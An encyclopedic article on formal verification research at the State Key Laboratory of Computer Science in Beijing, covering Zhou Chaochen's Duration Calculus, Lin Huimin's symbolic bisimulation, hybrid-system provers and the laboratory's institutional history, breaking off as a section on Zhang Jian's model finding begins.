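# Formal verification at the State Key Laboratory of Computer Science, Institute of Software, Chinese Academy of Sciences

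## The laboratory, its researchers and what formal verification means

The State Key Laboratory of Computer Science (SKLCS) in Beijing is part of the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (ISCAS). It is one of China's main centres for formal verification, which uses mathematical proof or exhaustive search to show that a computer system meets a precise statement of what it should do. Its best-known researchers in this field are Zhou Chaochen, who developed a logic for systems in which timing matters; Lin Huimin, who worked on comparing communicating processes without trying every data value; and Zhang Jian, who works on programs that search for solutions to logical conditions. More recently, researchers based there have set out to verify neural networks and automated driving systems. Some of this newer work may have grown out of the older work, while some may be connected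 to it only by location. The laboratory's name and membership have both changed, which affects how the two bodies of work can be linked.

### A gate and a train

Take a controller for a level crossing, where a road crosses a single railway track. The train is far away, near, or on the crossing. The gate across the road is open or closed. A *state* of the system is one combination of these, so there are six. A *transition* is a step from one state to another, and a first design might allow these:

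- a far train comes near;
- a near train moves onto the crossing;
- a train on the crossing leaves, and counts as far again;
- the controller closes the gate if the train is near;
- the controller opens the gate if the train is far.

The system starts with the train far away and the gate open. The train must never be on the crossing while the gate is open. A formal specification states this requirement in a mathematical language: in every state the system can reach, *train = on* implies *gate = closed*.

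If an engineer tests this controller a few hundred times and the gate motor is quick, every test passes. But the rules don't require the controller to lower the gate before the train reaches the crossing, so the train can roll onto the crossing while the gate is still up.

Model checking finds this without luck. A program starts from the initial state, follows every transition the rules allow, notes each new state, and stops when there are no more. Here it reaches the forbidden state in two steps and prints the path, which engineers call a counterexample. Suppose the designer now adds an interlock, so that a train may enter only if the gate is closed. The search then reaches five of the six states, and the missing one is the train on the crossing with the gate open. The requirement holds for runs of any length, since even an endless run only revisits those five states. Lin and Zhang, in *模型检测*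 ("Model checking"), date the technique to the early 1980s and put its appeal down to its simplicity and high degree of automation. (This Zhang is Zhang Wenhui, a colleague of Zhang Jian.)

The rule about the gate is a *safety* property, meaning that something bad never happens. Drivers also want a *liveness* property, which requires something good to happen eventually, in this case that a closed gate opens again. The repaired design does not guarantee this, because each new train may approach before the controller has raised the gate after the last one, so the gate could stay closed forever. Whether this is a real fault depends on the timetable, which the model does not include. To add a minimum gap between trains, a designer needs a language for describing lengths of time, such as Zhou's Duration Calculus.

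The number of states also limits exhaustive search. With *n* tracks the crossing has 2 × 3ⁿ states, which is 118,098 for ten tracks and about seven billion for twenty. Each search also covers only one value of *n*, whereas a proof can cover them all. Assume that trains enter only when the gate is closed, and that the gate opens only when every train is far. Consider the statement "if any train is on the crossing, the gate is closed". It is true at the start, when no train is there, and no step can make it false. A train that enters finds the gate closed. A train that approaches or leaves does not move the gate or put a new train on the crossing. Closing the gate keeps the statement true, and the gate opens only when the crossing is empty. By induction, the statement always holds, for any number of tracks. A statement that always holds is called an *invariant*.

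Constraint solving can do the tedious part of that argument. It means finding values that satisfy a set of conditions, or showing that none exist. The engineer uses the solver to look for a state in which the invariant holds and a permitted step after which it fails. For the single-track design without the interlock, the solver returns a state with a train near and the gate open, followed by one with a train on the crossing and the gate open. With the interlock, the solver shows that no such values exist, which proves the induction step. SAT solvers handle conditions on true-or-false variables, and SMT solvers add arithmetic and other theories. *Overview of Formal Methods* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, lists constraint solving, model checking and machine-assisted theorem proving as the main technologies of verification.

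For a program that computes a result and stops, the specification usually consists instead of a precondition on the starting state and a postcondition on the final state. The program is *partially correct* if, whenever it starts in a state that meets the precondition and then stops, the final state meets the postcondition. *Total correctness* also requires the program to stop whenever it starts in such a state.

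A verification method is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved, and *complete* if it can prove every true property of the kind it covers. Searching all the reachable states of the small crossing is both. Treating passed tests as a proof is not sound, as the first design showed. A faster checker might track the train and the gate separately. It would find that the train may be on the crossing and that the gate may be open, but because it doesn't record which positions occur together, it couldn't rule out both happening at once, even in the repaired design. This checker is sound because it never certifies an unsafe crossing, but incomplete because it fails to certify this safe one. Many practical tools accept incompleteness to save time.

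Neither word describes how well the model matches the world. If a gate jams open but its signal says it is closed, the proof is still valid, but a car can get hit. Wang and colleagues describe a specification of the environment as a set of assumptions. In the general form they give, a contract pairs the conditions the environment must satisfy with what the system guarantees if those conditions hold.

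### The institute and its laboratory

ISCAS was founded on 1 March 1985, according to RISC-V International, the association behind an open processor standard. The laboratory appears in reports from the 1990s as the Laboratory for Computer Science, without "State Key" in its name. It had gained that national designation by March 2008, when ten of its members published a survey of its work under the new name.

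That survey, *Basic research in computer science and software engineering at SKLCS* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2008), is the best evidence of what the laboratory was like. It lists concurrency theory, real-time systems, model checking and automated reasoning among the research topics, along with software process improvement, middleware, parallel algorithms, computer graphics and human-computer interaction. Its bibliography gives a rough idea of the proportions, though some groups publish more than others. Of the 108 entries, the first 23 concern concurrency, model checking and real-time systems, another 28 deal with software process and project management, and 18 with graphics. Formal methods were plainly one programme among several, so an SKLCS address on a paper, then or later, does not by itself show that the author worked with the verification groups.

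The survey also covers two older lines of work. Wang and colleagues recount that in the early 1980s Tang Zhisong proposed temporal logic as a single foundation for all of software development and began to build a system called XYZ on it. Temporal logic adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, so it can express both the safety and liveness requirements of the crossing naturally. Tang's 1983 paper described a programming environment based on this idea. Some twenty years later, Tang was still publishing on temporal logic, working with Li Guangyuan on a version for continuous time and its translation into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks.

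Dong Yunmei studied where specifications come from. Dong represented concepts as context-free languages, which are defined by the kind of grammar used for most programming languages, and designed an interactive algorithm for learning them. With colleagues, Dong then built SAQ, a system for acquiring formal specifications, and in 2002 published a theory of recursive functions over context-free languages.

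The laboratory's current status is unclear. In ISCAS's online repository, the record for the survey by Zhang and colleagues still lists the State Key Laboratory as the department, but the record is now in a collection named the Key Laboratory of Basic Software and Systems (基础软件与系统重点实验室). Yet in July 2026 the English ISCAS site still listed the old name first among its units. The next entry gives a sister laboratory under a title associated with its 2024 reorganisation, so a failure to update the page does not fully explain the old name. No known public source gives a date or a reason for the change.

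According to the ISCAS page *天基综合信息系统全国重点实验室*, three central ministries approved the institute's sister laboratory, the National Key Laboratory of Space Integrated Information System, in January 2024, and it originated in a laboratory established in 2005. At the Academy's Institute of Computing Technology, the State Key Laboratory of Processors grew out of an earlier one for computer architecture. Both changes are part of a national overhaul, which *Strategic thoughts on reconstruction of state key laboratories under new nationwide system* (Sun, 2022) treats as a way to reform how the state organises science. The Academy has also been reorganising its own Key Laboratories since 2021, and described that work as largely complete in *Laboratories* (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2025).

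SKLCS, or much of it, probably passed through one of these reorganisations. The new Chinese title has neither the word for "state" nor the word for "national" that the other two laboratories use. That would fit a laboratory in the Academy's own system, but this is a guess based on the name.

Zhan Naijun's affiliation on the 2008 survey was SKLCS. By 2019 Zhan was publishing from ISCAS's separate laboratory for space systems, and has since moved to Peking University.

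### The researchers and formal methods in China

Zhan also wrote, with Jim Woodcock, Ji Wang and Mingshuai Chen, an insiders' history of the field, which the journal *Formal Aspects of Computing* accepted in December 2025. *A Brief History of Formal Methods in China* begins in the early 1950s, when several logicians turned from mathematics to theoretical computer science and argued for using logic to make computing more rigorous. The large expansion came in the 1980s, after the country's reform and opening-up, with computer scientists who had studied or worked in Britain, the United States and elsewhere, such as Li Wei, who received a doctorate from Edinburgh in 1983 and later became president of Beihang University. The four credit a more recent wave of returning young scholars with strengthening the field again. Public money also helped, through a major research plan on trustworthy software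 that the National Natural Science Foundation of China launched in 2007, with formal methods as one of its main approaches.

Lin Huimin fits the 1980s pattern closely. Lin graduated from Fuzhou University in 1982, took a doctorate at ISCAS in 1986 and has worked there since, with research fellowships at Edinburgh (1986–87) and Sussex (1990–93), according to the CV on X-MOL's *林惠民*. With the British-based computer scientist Matthew Hennessy, Lin proposed symbolic bisimulation, which uses conditions on data to prove that two processes behave alike. Lin became a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 1999. Fuzhou University's talk announcement *林惠民院士学术报告* (2014) identified Lin as the director of SKLCS and described Lin's proof tool PAM as the world's first general verification tool for process algebras, the family of notations for communicating processes. Such announcements tend to overstate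 a speaker's achievements, but PAM shows that Lin built working software as well as developing theory.

Zhang Jian is listed first among the 2008 survey's ten authors. Zhang's papers in its bibliography range from SAT solving and finite model finding (the search for small structures that satisfy a set of logical formulas) to automatic generation of test data for C programs. This range matters for the later history because the same kind of search is used for both proof and testing.

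Zhou Chaochen is the eldest of the three, and Zhou's main contribution, Duration Calculus, owes the least to the laboratory. Born in 1937, Zhou studied mathematics and mechanics at Peking University and did postgraduate work at the Academy's Institute of Computing Technology from 1963 to 1967. According to China Vitae, Zhou worked on operating systems and networks in the late 1960s and turned to formal methods of program design in the mid-1970s. Zhou developed Duration Calculus with Tony Hoare and Anders Ravn during a stay at Oxford between 1989 and 1992, as part of ProCoS, a European project on provably correct systems.

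Zhou went from Oxford to Macau rather than Beijing. The United Nations University had just set up its International Institute for Software Technology there, with the Danish computer scientist Dines Bjørner as first director. Zhan and the other historians consider its founding a milestone for formal methods in China. Zhou was principal research fellow from 1992 and director from 1997 to 2002. The institute also attracted younger researchers such as Zhiming Liu, who had taken a master's degree at ISCAS in 1988 and a doctorate at Warwick.

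Zhou retired in 2002 and returned to Beijing. By then Duration Calculus was more than ten years old, with roots in Oxford, Denmark and Macau. Its connection with SKLCS is nonetheless documented in the 2008 survey, which cites the original 1991 article, Zhou's later book with Michael Hansen, and a study in which Zhan and a co-author used the logic to formalise scheduling theories.

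## Zhou Chaochen's Duration Calculus and the verification of timed and hybrid systems

Some safety rules limit how long a system may spend in a bad state without forbidding the state altogether. The standard example is a gas burner. Gas must flow for a moment before it can ignite, and if the flame goes out, gas keeps flowing until the controller detects the failure and closes the valve. Some leakage is therefore unavoidable, but it is harmless if ventilation clears the gas fast enough. Hansen and Zhou (1997), in *Duration Calculus: Logical Foundations*, state the requirement that gas may leak for at most one twentieth of any interval lasting at least one minute.

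Ordinary temporal logic cannot directly express a limit on total leak time. Its formulas are true or false at single moments, so they can require that a leak never happens or always ends, but they don't add up the lengths of separate leaks. Some older logics could limit the time between two events, but that isn't enough because flame failures are random and several short leaks may fall within the same minute. Zhou's Duration Calculus therefore takes accumulated time as its basic quantity.

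### States, durations and chop

The calculus treats time as the real numbers and a *state* as a function of time whose value is 0 or 1. *Leak*(*t*) is 1 if gas is leaking at time *t* and 0 otherwise. States combine like logical statements, so a designer can define *Leak* as "gas is flowing and there is no flame".

Formulas are true or false of whole intervals. For an interval from *b* to *e*, ℓ is the length, *e* − *b*. The *duration* ∫*Leak* is the integral of *Leak* from *b* to *e*, which is the number of seconds of leaking. If gas leaks from second 3 to second 4 and from second 40 to second 40.5, ∫*Leak* over the first minute is 1.5.

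The operator ⌢, pronounced "chop", splits an interval in two. The formula φ⌢ψ holds from *b* to *e* if, for some point *m* between them, φ holds from *b* to *m* and ψ holds from *m* to *e*. With chop one can define □φ, which means that φ holds on every subinterval. The abbreviation ⌈*S*⌉ means that *S* holds throughout an interval of positive length, or formally that ∫*S* = ℓ and ℓ > 0. *S* may fail at isolated instants, since they contribute nothing to the integral.

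Hansen and Zhou write the burner's requirement as

ℓ ≥ 60 ⇒ 20∫*Leak* ≤ ℓ

and the two decisions of a proposed design as

- □(⌈*Leak*⌉ ⇒ ℓ ≤ 1), so each leak lasts at most one second;
- □(⌈*Leak*⌉⌢⌈¬*Leak*⌉⌢⌈*Leak*⌉ ⇒ ℓ ≥ 30), so leaks are at least 30 seconds apart.

The separation formula requires the gap between two leaks to last at least 30 seconds, even though ℓ also includes some leaking time at each end. This is because □ covers every subinterval, including those that contain only an arbitrarily short part of each leak. If all of these last at least 30 seconds, the gap must too.

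Other notations can handle the burner if they have some form of integral. Lamport's *Hybrid Systems in TLA+* (1993) specifies the same burner at three levels of detail in a temporal logic of states and steps, and offers the specification for comparison with a Duration Calculus treatment.

### Why the burner is safe

Suppose an interval lasts ℓ seconds and contains all or part of *n* leaks. The *n* − 1 gaps between them take up at least 30(*n* − 1) seconds, so *n* is at most ℓ/30 + 1. Each leak lasts at most one second, so the total leak time is at most ℓ/30 + 1 seconds, which is no more than ℓ/20 exactly when ℓ is at least 60.

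The real worst case is slightly milder because the leaks also take time. Three full leaks need 63 seconds, so the leaking fraction is one twenty-first. The requirement needs a minimum interval length because leaks can exceed the limit over shorter intervals. For example, two full leaks fit into 32 seconds and take up one sixteenth of that time.

A proof in the calculus follows the same argument, but every step has to come from an axiom or a rule:

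1. Derive from the design that ∫*Leak* ≤ 1 on every interval of at most 30 seconds. If such an interval contained parts of two leaks, trimming both ends would leave a leak, a gap and a leak in less than 30 seconds, which the design forbids. So it contains at most one leak, of at most one second.
2. Chop an interval of at least 60 seconds into as many 30-second pieces as will fit, plus a shorter remainder. There are at most ℓ/30 + 1 pieces.
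3. Apply the axiom that durations add up across a chop: if ∫*S* = *x* on one part and ∫*S* = *y* on the next, then ∫*S* = *x* + *y* on the whole. This gives ∫*Leak* ≤ ℓ/30 + 1.
4. Use arithmetic to conclude that 20∫*Leak* ≤ ℓ.

Step 1 relies on the unstated assumption that every interval consists of finitely many leaking and non-leaking stretches. The calculus has an induction rule to handle this assumption. To prove a property of all intervals, one proves it for intervals of length zero, then shows that it still holds after extending an interval by a stretch in which *S* is true throughout or false throughout.

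### Who made the calculus, and where

Zhiming Liu, a former student of Zhou's, joined the group in Denmark in October 1991. In a memoir in BCS-FACS's *FACS FACTS Issue 2025-2* (2025), he recalls that just before the first publication went to press, colleagues discovered that this induction rule, which the authors had presented as a theorem, wasn't valid in general. Liu suggested adopting it as an axiom instead, and Zhou agreed. Adopting an invalid rule would normally make a logic unsound, but it is safe here because Hansen and Zhou admit only states that switch finitely often in any bounded interval, and their proof of soundness depends on this restriction.

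The memoir makes its own slip by omitting the final ⌈*Leak*⌉ from the separation formula. As printed, the formula fails whenever a leak stops, because an interval around that moment can always be shorter than 30 seconds.

Zhou, Hoare and Ravn published *A Calculus of Durations* in 1991. Zhou and Ravn were both visiting Hoare at Oxford at the time. The paper came out of the ProCoS project, which ran in two phases from 1989 to 1995 and aimed to link requirements, programs, compilers and hardware by proof. According to Bowen, Fränzle and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences from the European ProCoS Projects*, the calculus was not foreseen in the original proposal.

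Participants disagree about which talk prompted the duration calculus, but everyone who names the speaker names Erling Sørensen, a Danish expert on safety analysis. Dines Bjørner remembers a talk at a project meeting in Viborg about spikes in electrical switching circuits, after which Zhou, Hoare and Ravn conceived the calculus in an hour at a whiteboard. Michael Hansen, who sat next to Zhou at the Viborg workshop in December 1990, remembers a talk about gas burners, during which Zhou whispered that requirements are properties of intervals and that state duration matters. Liu heard from Zhou that Sørensen had ended a gas burner talk with a challenge to find a suitable logic, and says the calculus took about a year to develop. The gas burner version is more likely, since Zhou also traces the research to that case study in *An introduction to duration calculus*, but the whiteboard session may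 well have happened too.

Much of the early development took place in Denmark. Bowen and colleagues recount that Ravn, Hans Rischel and Kirsten Mark Hansen produced the first formal correctness proof for the gas burner case study. Liu, Ravn, Sørensen and Zhou added probabilities to the calculus, so that an engineer could calculate the probability that a burner with an unreliable flame detector meets its requirement. From 1992 the Macau institute became the main centre for the theory. Zhou was officially on leave from ISCAS during those years, according to the 1997 paper with Michael Hansen. Zhou and Hansen collected the results in a 2004 monograph, *Duration Calculus: A Formal Approach to Real-Time Systems*, whose publisher lists Zhou at ISCAS in Beijing.

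### What the calculus can prove, and what a computer can decide

Hansen and Zhou proved the calculus sound and relatively complete, meaning that every true formula has a proof if all the true formulas of interval logic over the real numbers are taken as given. Interval logic is the part of the system with chop and ℓ but without durations. Some such assumption is unavoidable because no first-order system of axioms can describe the real numbers uniquely. The theorem therefore shows that the axioms and induction rules for durations add no incompleteness beyond that of interval logic over the real numbers.

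Completeness guarantees that a proof exists, but an engineer would also like a program that takes any formula and reports whether it is true. If such a program can exist for a class of formulas, the class is *decidable*. Here a great deal depends on whether time is continuous or *discrete*, meaning that states can change and intervals can begin, end or split only at whole-number times. The results that Hansen and Zhou set out are these:

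| Formulas built with "not", "or" and chop from | Discrete time | Continuous time |
|---|---|---|
| ⌈*S*⌉ only | decidable | decidable |
| ⌈*S*⌉ and ℓ = *k*, for a fixed whole number *k* > 0 | decidable | undecidable |
| ∫*S*₁ = ∫*S*₂ | undecidable | undecidable |
| ⌈*S*⌉, ℓ = *x* and "there is an *x*" | undecidable | undecidable |

For discrete time, the decision procedure turns a formula into a set of strings, in which each letter records which states hold during one unit of time. ⌈*P*⌉ becomes the set of all non-empty strings in which *P* holds at every letter. Chop joins strings from two sets end to end, and negation gives all the strings outside a formula's set. Each of these sets can be recognised by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed amount of memory, and checking whether the automaton accepts any string is routine. If it accepts none, no behaviour satisfies the formula.

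In continuous time, any stretch of *P* splits into two stretches of *P*, so ⌈*P*⌉ ⇒ ⌈*P*⌉⌢⌈*P*⌉ is always true and a letter can't stand for a fixed length. In discrete time, the formula fails for a stretch one unit long. Zhou, Hansen and Peter Sestoft handled continuous time by letting repeated letters merge into one after each chop.

The undecidability proofs encode a run of a simple computer with two counters as a pattern of states over time. No program can determine in general whether such a computer ever halts, so no program can decide the formulas either. With ℓ = *k* and continuous time, a counter's value is the number of times a state switches on within *k* seconds, which can be arbitrarily large. If formulas can compare two durations, the logic is undecidable even in discrete time. One state records additions to a counter and another records subtractions, and the counter is at zero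 when their durations are equal.

These limits affect the burner. Its requirement compares ∫*Leak* with ℓ, and since neither has an upper bound, no finite automaton can check it as written, even in whole seconds. But it is enough to check intervals of between 60 and 120 seconds, because any longer interval splits into pieces of that length, and if each piece meets the one-twentieth limit, so does the whole. An automaton can check this bounded version in discrete time. The version of the case study by Ravn, Rischel and Kirsten Mark Hansen also uses fixed bounds, such as at most four seconds of leaking in any interval of up to 30 seconds. Hansen and Zhou showed that its requirements fit the decidable class for discrete time.

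Even when the logic is decidable, checking a formula can take impractically long. Each negation can make the automaton exponentially larger, and because negations can be nested, no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time. Early results were better in practice. Jens Skakkebæk and Sestoft checked a 3,775-character formula about a protocol that keeps two programs from using the same resource at once, in roughly twelve minutes on a workstation with 128 MB of memory. People who write specifications rarely nest negations deeply, because they find such formulas too hard to follow.

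Later tools have generally worked with restricted parts of the logic. *A Survey on Temporal Logics* (2010) found no general model-checking technique for the full calculus. Even the burner's separation formula is hard to check because it contains chop. *Towards Approximate Model Checking DC and PDC Specifications* (2012) proposes approximating the formula by counting leaks and gaps, so that an interval with two leaks and one gap must last at least 30 seconds.

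Martin Fränzle, who joined ProCoS as a student in Kiel, instead changed the mathematical model to match real digital hardware more closely, which gave larger decidable classes. He later applied the idea to hybrid systems, where it led to procedures that give an answer whenever tiny changes to the system's parameters would not alter the verdict. This restriction may matter little in engineering, since a design whose safety depends on an infinitely precise constant is a bad design.

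### From timing to motion

The burner model records only whether gas is leaking. In a train or a spacecraft, position and speed change continuously under physical laws while software makes decisions at separate moments. Such a system is called a *hybrid system*. Zhou, Ravn and Hansen extended the calculus to hybrid systems during ProCoS. Zhou, Wang Ji and Ravn then used this extension to define a language for networks of communicating discrete and continuous processes.

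Zhan Naijun is the clearest personal link between this work and Beijing. According to Liu's BCS-FACS memoir, Zhan was a fellow at the Macau institute and wrote a doctoral thesis under Zhou, part of which went into the 2004 monograph. *A higher-order duration calculus and its completeness* (Zhan 2000) lists Zhan's address at the Computer Science Laboratory of ISCAS. "Higher-order" means that formulas can refer to "some state" or "every state", whereas the basic calculus allows this only for numbers. This is useful for describing a program's private variables. The paper also covers *super-dense computation*, in which a program performs several steps in order without any time passing. This is a reasonable simplification for a controller that computes in nanoseconds and reads its sensors once a second.

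The main language in the later work is Hybrid CSP, or HCSP. It adds differential equations to Communicating Sequential Processes, Hoare's notation for programs that exchange messages. An HCSP process for a train might follow the equations of motion until the train reaches a marker, then send a message to the controller and wait for permission to continue.

To prove things about such processes, researchers adapted *Hoare logic*, which derives a program's postcondition from its precondition. A postcondition describes only the end of a run, but a train must stay within its speed limit throughout, so the early hybrid versions added a Duration Calculus formula about the whole run. Zhan and Zhou wrote "A calculus for hybrid CSP" with five others, and *Dynamic Logic of Communicating Hybrid Programs* (2023) cites it as earlier work. *Compositional Hoare-style Reasoning about Hybrid CSP in the Duration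 Calculus* (Guelev, Wang and Zhan, 2017) still used ∫*S* and chop in recognisable form, but allowed infinite intervals to cover processes that never finish.

Later work relies less on Duration Calculus. *A Generalized Hybrid Hoare Logic* (2023) replaces the earlier systems based on it with a simpler one, and proves that the new system is sound and relatively complete in two senses. "Continuous" completeness takes the truths about differential equations as given, while "discrete" completeness takes only truths about step-by-step approximations. The rules are available in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof.

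*HHLPy* (2022), from SKLCS, describes a more automatic prover for HCSP processes that run on their own, without communication. The user writes a precondition, a postcondition and suitable invariants into the program. HHLPy generates the mathematical statements needed to complete the proof and sends them to Z3, an SMT solver, or to the Wolfram Engine, a computer algebra system. Invariants avoid the need to solve the differential equation. For example, if *x* starts at 1 or more and changes at the rate *x*², the solver only has to confirm that *x*² ≥ 0, which means that *x* can't fall and *x* ≥ 1 is an invariant.

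*Mars 2.0* (2024) makes clear that HHLPy's rules for differential equations come from differential dynamic logic, André Platzer's logic for hybrid systems. The rules had to be adapted somewhat because an HCSP process follows its equation until a stated condition fails, while a process in differential dynamic logic may stop earlier. The HHLPy team tested the prover on benchmarks from KeYmaera X, the main tool for that logic, and on translated Simulink and Stateflow models, the block diagrams in which many engineers design controllers. MARS, the larger toolchain that includes HHLPy, also generates code. These tools are connected to Zhou's work through people and a modelling language, but not through the rules for continuous motion.

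### Landing on the Moon

In 2014 Zhao Hengjun, Zhan and colleagues published a study of the control program for a lunar lander. They chose the slow descent, which begins about 30 metres above the surface and is one of six phases of the powered landing. The lander should sink at 2 metres per second, and the program adjusts the engine's thrust every 0.128 seconds to keep it at that speed. The team set out to prove that the speed always stays within 0.05 metres per second of the target.

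Their model tracks height, vertical speed and mass. The thrust is constant between adjustments, but the lander becomes lighter as it burns fuel, so the same thrust accelerates it more and more. The equations therefore divide by a changing mass, which makes them awkward for methods that work with polynomials. The team replaced thrust divided by mass with a single variable, *w*. In the resulting polynomial equations, the speed changes at the rate *w* minus lunar gravity, and *w* grows at a rate proportional to *w*².

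Simulation and bounded model checking could examine the descent only for particular starting points or a limited time. For a proof without a time limit, the researchers needed an invariant, a region of speeds and values of *w* that the lander cannot leave, whether the engine is burning steadily or the program is changing the thrust. They used numerical optimisation to find a polynomial that describes such a region and completed the argument in HHL Prover, an interactive predecessor of HHLPy. The speed limit held in the model, and they reported no fault in the program for this phase. The proof did not cover the other five phases.

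Since Zhan's move to Peking University, the researcher who most directly connects Duration Calculus with these hybrid-system tools has worked outside ISCAS.

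## Lin Huimin's symbolic process theory and Zhang Jian's constraint solving

The gas burner has only one true-or-false condition to track. Most software also passes numbers and messages, which may take infinitely many values, so a checker that treats each value as a separate case may never finish. Lin Huimin and Zhang Jian both replace the list of values with conditions such as *x* ≥ 0, which can cover infinitely many values. Lin used such conditions to prove that communicating processes behave alike, and Zhang develops constraint solvers to find values that satisfy them.

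### When two processes behave alike

In Lin's field, a *process* is a component that sends and receives values on named channels. Its *transition graph* has a node for each state and a labelled arrow for each transition. Here are two processes that compute absolute values:

- *A* reads an integer *x* on channel *c*, sends |*x*| on channel *d* and starts again.
- *B* reads *x* on *c*, sends *x* on *d* if *x* ≥ 0 and −*x* otherwise, and starts again.

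Someone who watches only the channels could not tell *A* from *B*. Computer scientists make this precise with *bisimulation*, a way of pairing the states of two processes. Whenever one state in a pair can take a step, the other must be able to take a step with the same label, and the two new states must also form a pair. The processes are equivalent if some bisimulation pairs their starting states.

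Bisimilarity is stricter than having the same possible sequences of messages. Suppose one drinks machine takes a coin and lets the buyer choose tea or coffee, while another picks the drink at random when the coin is inserted. Both allow the same sequences, but they are not bisimilar, because after the coin the random machine may offer only tea.

The usual algorithms compare two graphs state by state and need both to be finite. But *A* can read any integer, so it has infinitely many transitions from its starting state. *Symbolic Bisimulations*, a 1992 University of Sussex report by Hennessy and Lin, replaces them with one symbolic transition, *c*?*x*, which means "read some value *x* on *c*". A symbolic transition can also carry a guard, a condition that must hold for the step to be possible. The *symbolic transition graph* of *A* has two nodes and two arrows. The graph of *B* has two nodes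 and three arrows, because *B* has separate arrows for sending *x*, with the guard *x* ≥ 0, and sending −*x*, with the guard *x* < 0.

The comparison now takes a few lines:

1. Both processes read a number. Call it *x* in both.
2. *A* is about to send |*x*|. Neither of *B*'s sending steps matches this for every *x*, so split on whether *x* ≥ 0.
3. If *x* ≥ 0, *B* sends *x*. The steps match provided that *x* ≥ 0 ⇒ |*x*| = *x*.
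4. If *x* < 0, *B* sends −*x*. The steps match provided that *x* < 0 ⇒ |*x*| = −*x*.
5. Both processes are back where they started, and the comparison already covers that pair of states.

Only the two conditions about integers remain. Both are true, so *A* and *B* are equivalent.

Sometimes the data also determine which branch of one process corresponds to which branch of the other. In an example from the report, two processes each read *x* and then choose freely between two branches. In the first process, one branch offers action *f* if *x* = 0 and *g* otherwise, and the other always offers *h*. In the second, one branch offers *f* if *x* = 0 and *h* otherwise, and the other offers *h* if *x* = 0 and *g* otherwise. The processes are equivalent because their branches can be paired for every value of *x*, but the pairing when *x* = 0 is the reverse of the pairing for other values. Hennessy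 and Lin's definition therefore allows the possible values of the data to be split into new cases at every step, as long as the cases together cover every possibility.

Their main theorem is that two processes are symbolically bisimilar under a condition *b* exactly when they are bisimilar in the ordinary sense for all values that satisfy *b*. The proof assumes a language of conditions rich enough to describe when any two states are equivalent. They also gave an algorithm that finds the most general such condition. If one process is about to send |*x*| and another is about to send plain *x*, and both then stop, the algorithm returns |*x*| = *x*, which simplifies to *x* ≥ 0. It visits each pair of nodes at most once, so it always finishes on a finite symbolic graph. (The graphs must also obey a rule about reusing variable names.)

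The theory has two versions, which differ on when a process chooses how to read its input. Suppose one process can read a number in two ways, one of which lets it continue only if the number is even and the other only if it is odd. A second process can either read any number and continue, or read any number and stop. *Early* bisimulation treats the two as equivalent because, whatever the number, both can continue and both can get stuck. *Late* bisimulation distinguishes them because each process has to choose its way of reading before the number arrives.

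### Proofs that depend on the data

The algorithm reduces a question about processes to a question about data, which must still be answered. Suppose a process reads several integers and sends 1 if a certain polynomial in them equals zero, and 0 otherwise. If the polynomial has no integer solution, and only then, the process is equivalent to one that always sends 0. No program can decide for every polynomial whether it has an integer solution, and Hennessy and Lin acknowledge that this limit is unavoidable. The conditions for *A* and *B* are easier because they involve only comparison and change of sign, and programs can decide all statements about integers that use only addition and comparison.

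Hennessy and Lin, in *Proof Systems for Message-Passing Process Algebras* (1993), build this division of labour into proof rules. A statement in their system has the form *b* ▷ *t* = *u*, meaning that processes *t* and *u* are equivalent for all values that satisfy *b*. Under the output rule, if *b* implies that two expressions are equal, and *t* = *u* under *b*, then sending one expression and continuing as *t* is equivalent to sending the other and continuing as *u*. Another rule, CUT, combines cases. If *b* implies *b*₁ or *b*₂, and *t* = *u* under each, then *t* = *u* under *b*. For one round of *A* and *B*, a proof uses the output rule once for each sign of *x* and then CUT to combine the results.

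In the rule for input, the condition must not mention the variable that the process is about to read. Otherwise, one could start from the condition *x* = 1 and "prove" that a process that reads *x* and sends it back is equivalent to one that reads *x* and always sends 1.

Hennessy and Lin proved their rules sound and complete for processes without recursion, so the rules cover one round of *A* and *B* but not the endless loop. Completeness is relative, as it was for Duration Calculus. Every true equation has a proof if a separate method can answer all questions about data. Older tools avoided these questions by listing every value, which required a finite set. Even when processes could send only "true" and "false", their descriptions could grow exponentially.

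Lin did not need the separate method for one important family of processes, those of the *pi-calculus*. There, the messages are themselves names of channels, so a process can receive the name of a new channel and start using it, much as a mobile phone switches to a new base station. The only test a process can make on names is whether two of them are the same. *Symbolic Bisimulations and Proof Systems for the π-Calculus* (1994) therefore uses conditions that are lists of equalities and inequalities between names, and shows how to check whether one list implies another in time proportional to their length. The number of cases is finite, one for each way of deciding which names are equal, but it grows from five for three names to 115,975 for ten.

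The resulting proof systems are sound and complete for early and late bisimulation, again without recursion, since no such system can exist for the full calculus. Lin was at Sussex when he wrote this paper but gave the Beijing laboratory as his affiliation, so the paper is an early documented link between symbolic bisimulation and the future SKLCS. Lin's *Complete inference systems for weak bisimulation equivalences in the π-calculus* (2003) deals with weak bisimulation, which ignores a process's internal steps.

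Checking equivalence is useful when an engineer has a simple reference process to compare against. Often there is only a list of required properties, which calls for model checking. *Model checking value-passing processes* (Lin, 2001) gave an algorithm for this that represents processes as graphs. The graphs have assignments on their transitions, such as *n* := *n* + 1, so one node can represent a counter at every value. The properties are written in a version of the *mu-calculus*, a temporal logic that defines "always" and "eventually" through repeated calculation, with added statements about data. The algorithm fills in input values during the search and generates states only when the calculation needs them. It also handles properties that nest "always" and "eventually" in any order, such as "the server answers infinitely often".

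Li, Chen and colleagues modified these graphs in *Variant of STGA and its bisimulation checking*, moving each assignment to after the action to handle weak bisimulation. In *Extended symbolic transition graphs with assignment*, Deng and Lin (2005) combined the advantages of assigning before and after the action, and found that this considerably reduced verification time and memory in most cases.

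Researchers have also applied the theory to security. They study cryptographic protocols using the applied pi-calculus, in which processes can send structured messages, such as encrypted ones. Earlier symbolic methods for this calculus were sound but incomplete, so they could miss true equivalences. In *A complete symbolic bisimulation for full applied pi calculus* (2012), Liu and Lin, who listed SKLCS as their address, gave a sound and complete method that covers processes that can copy themselves without limit.

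### Filling in tables

Zhang Jian's early work was on finding an object that satisfies given conditions. In *finite model finding*, the object is usually one or more operation tables, and the conditions are algebraic laws. According to *Complete Symmetry Breaking for Finite Models* (2025), Forsythe used a computer as early as 1955 to list the four-element semigroups, whose tables obey the associative law.

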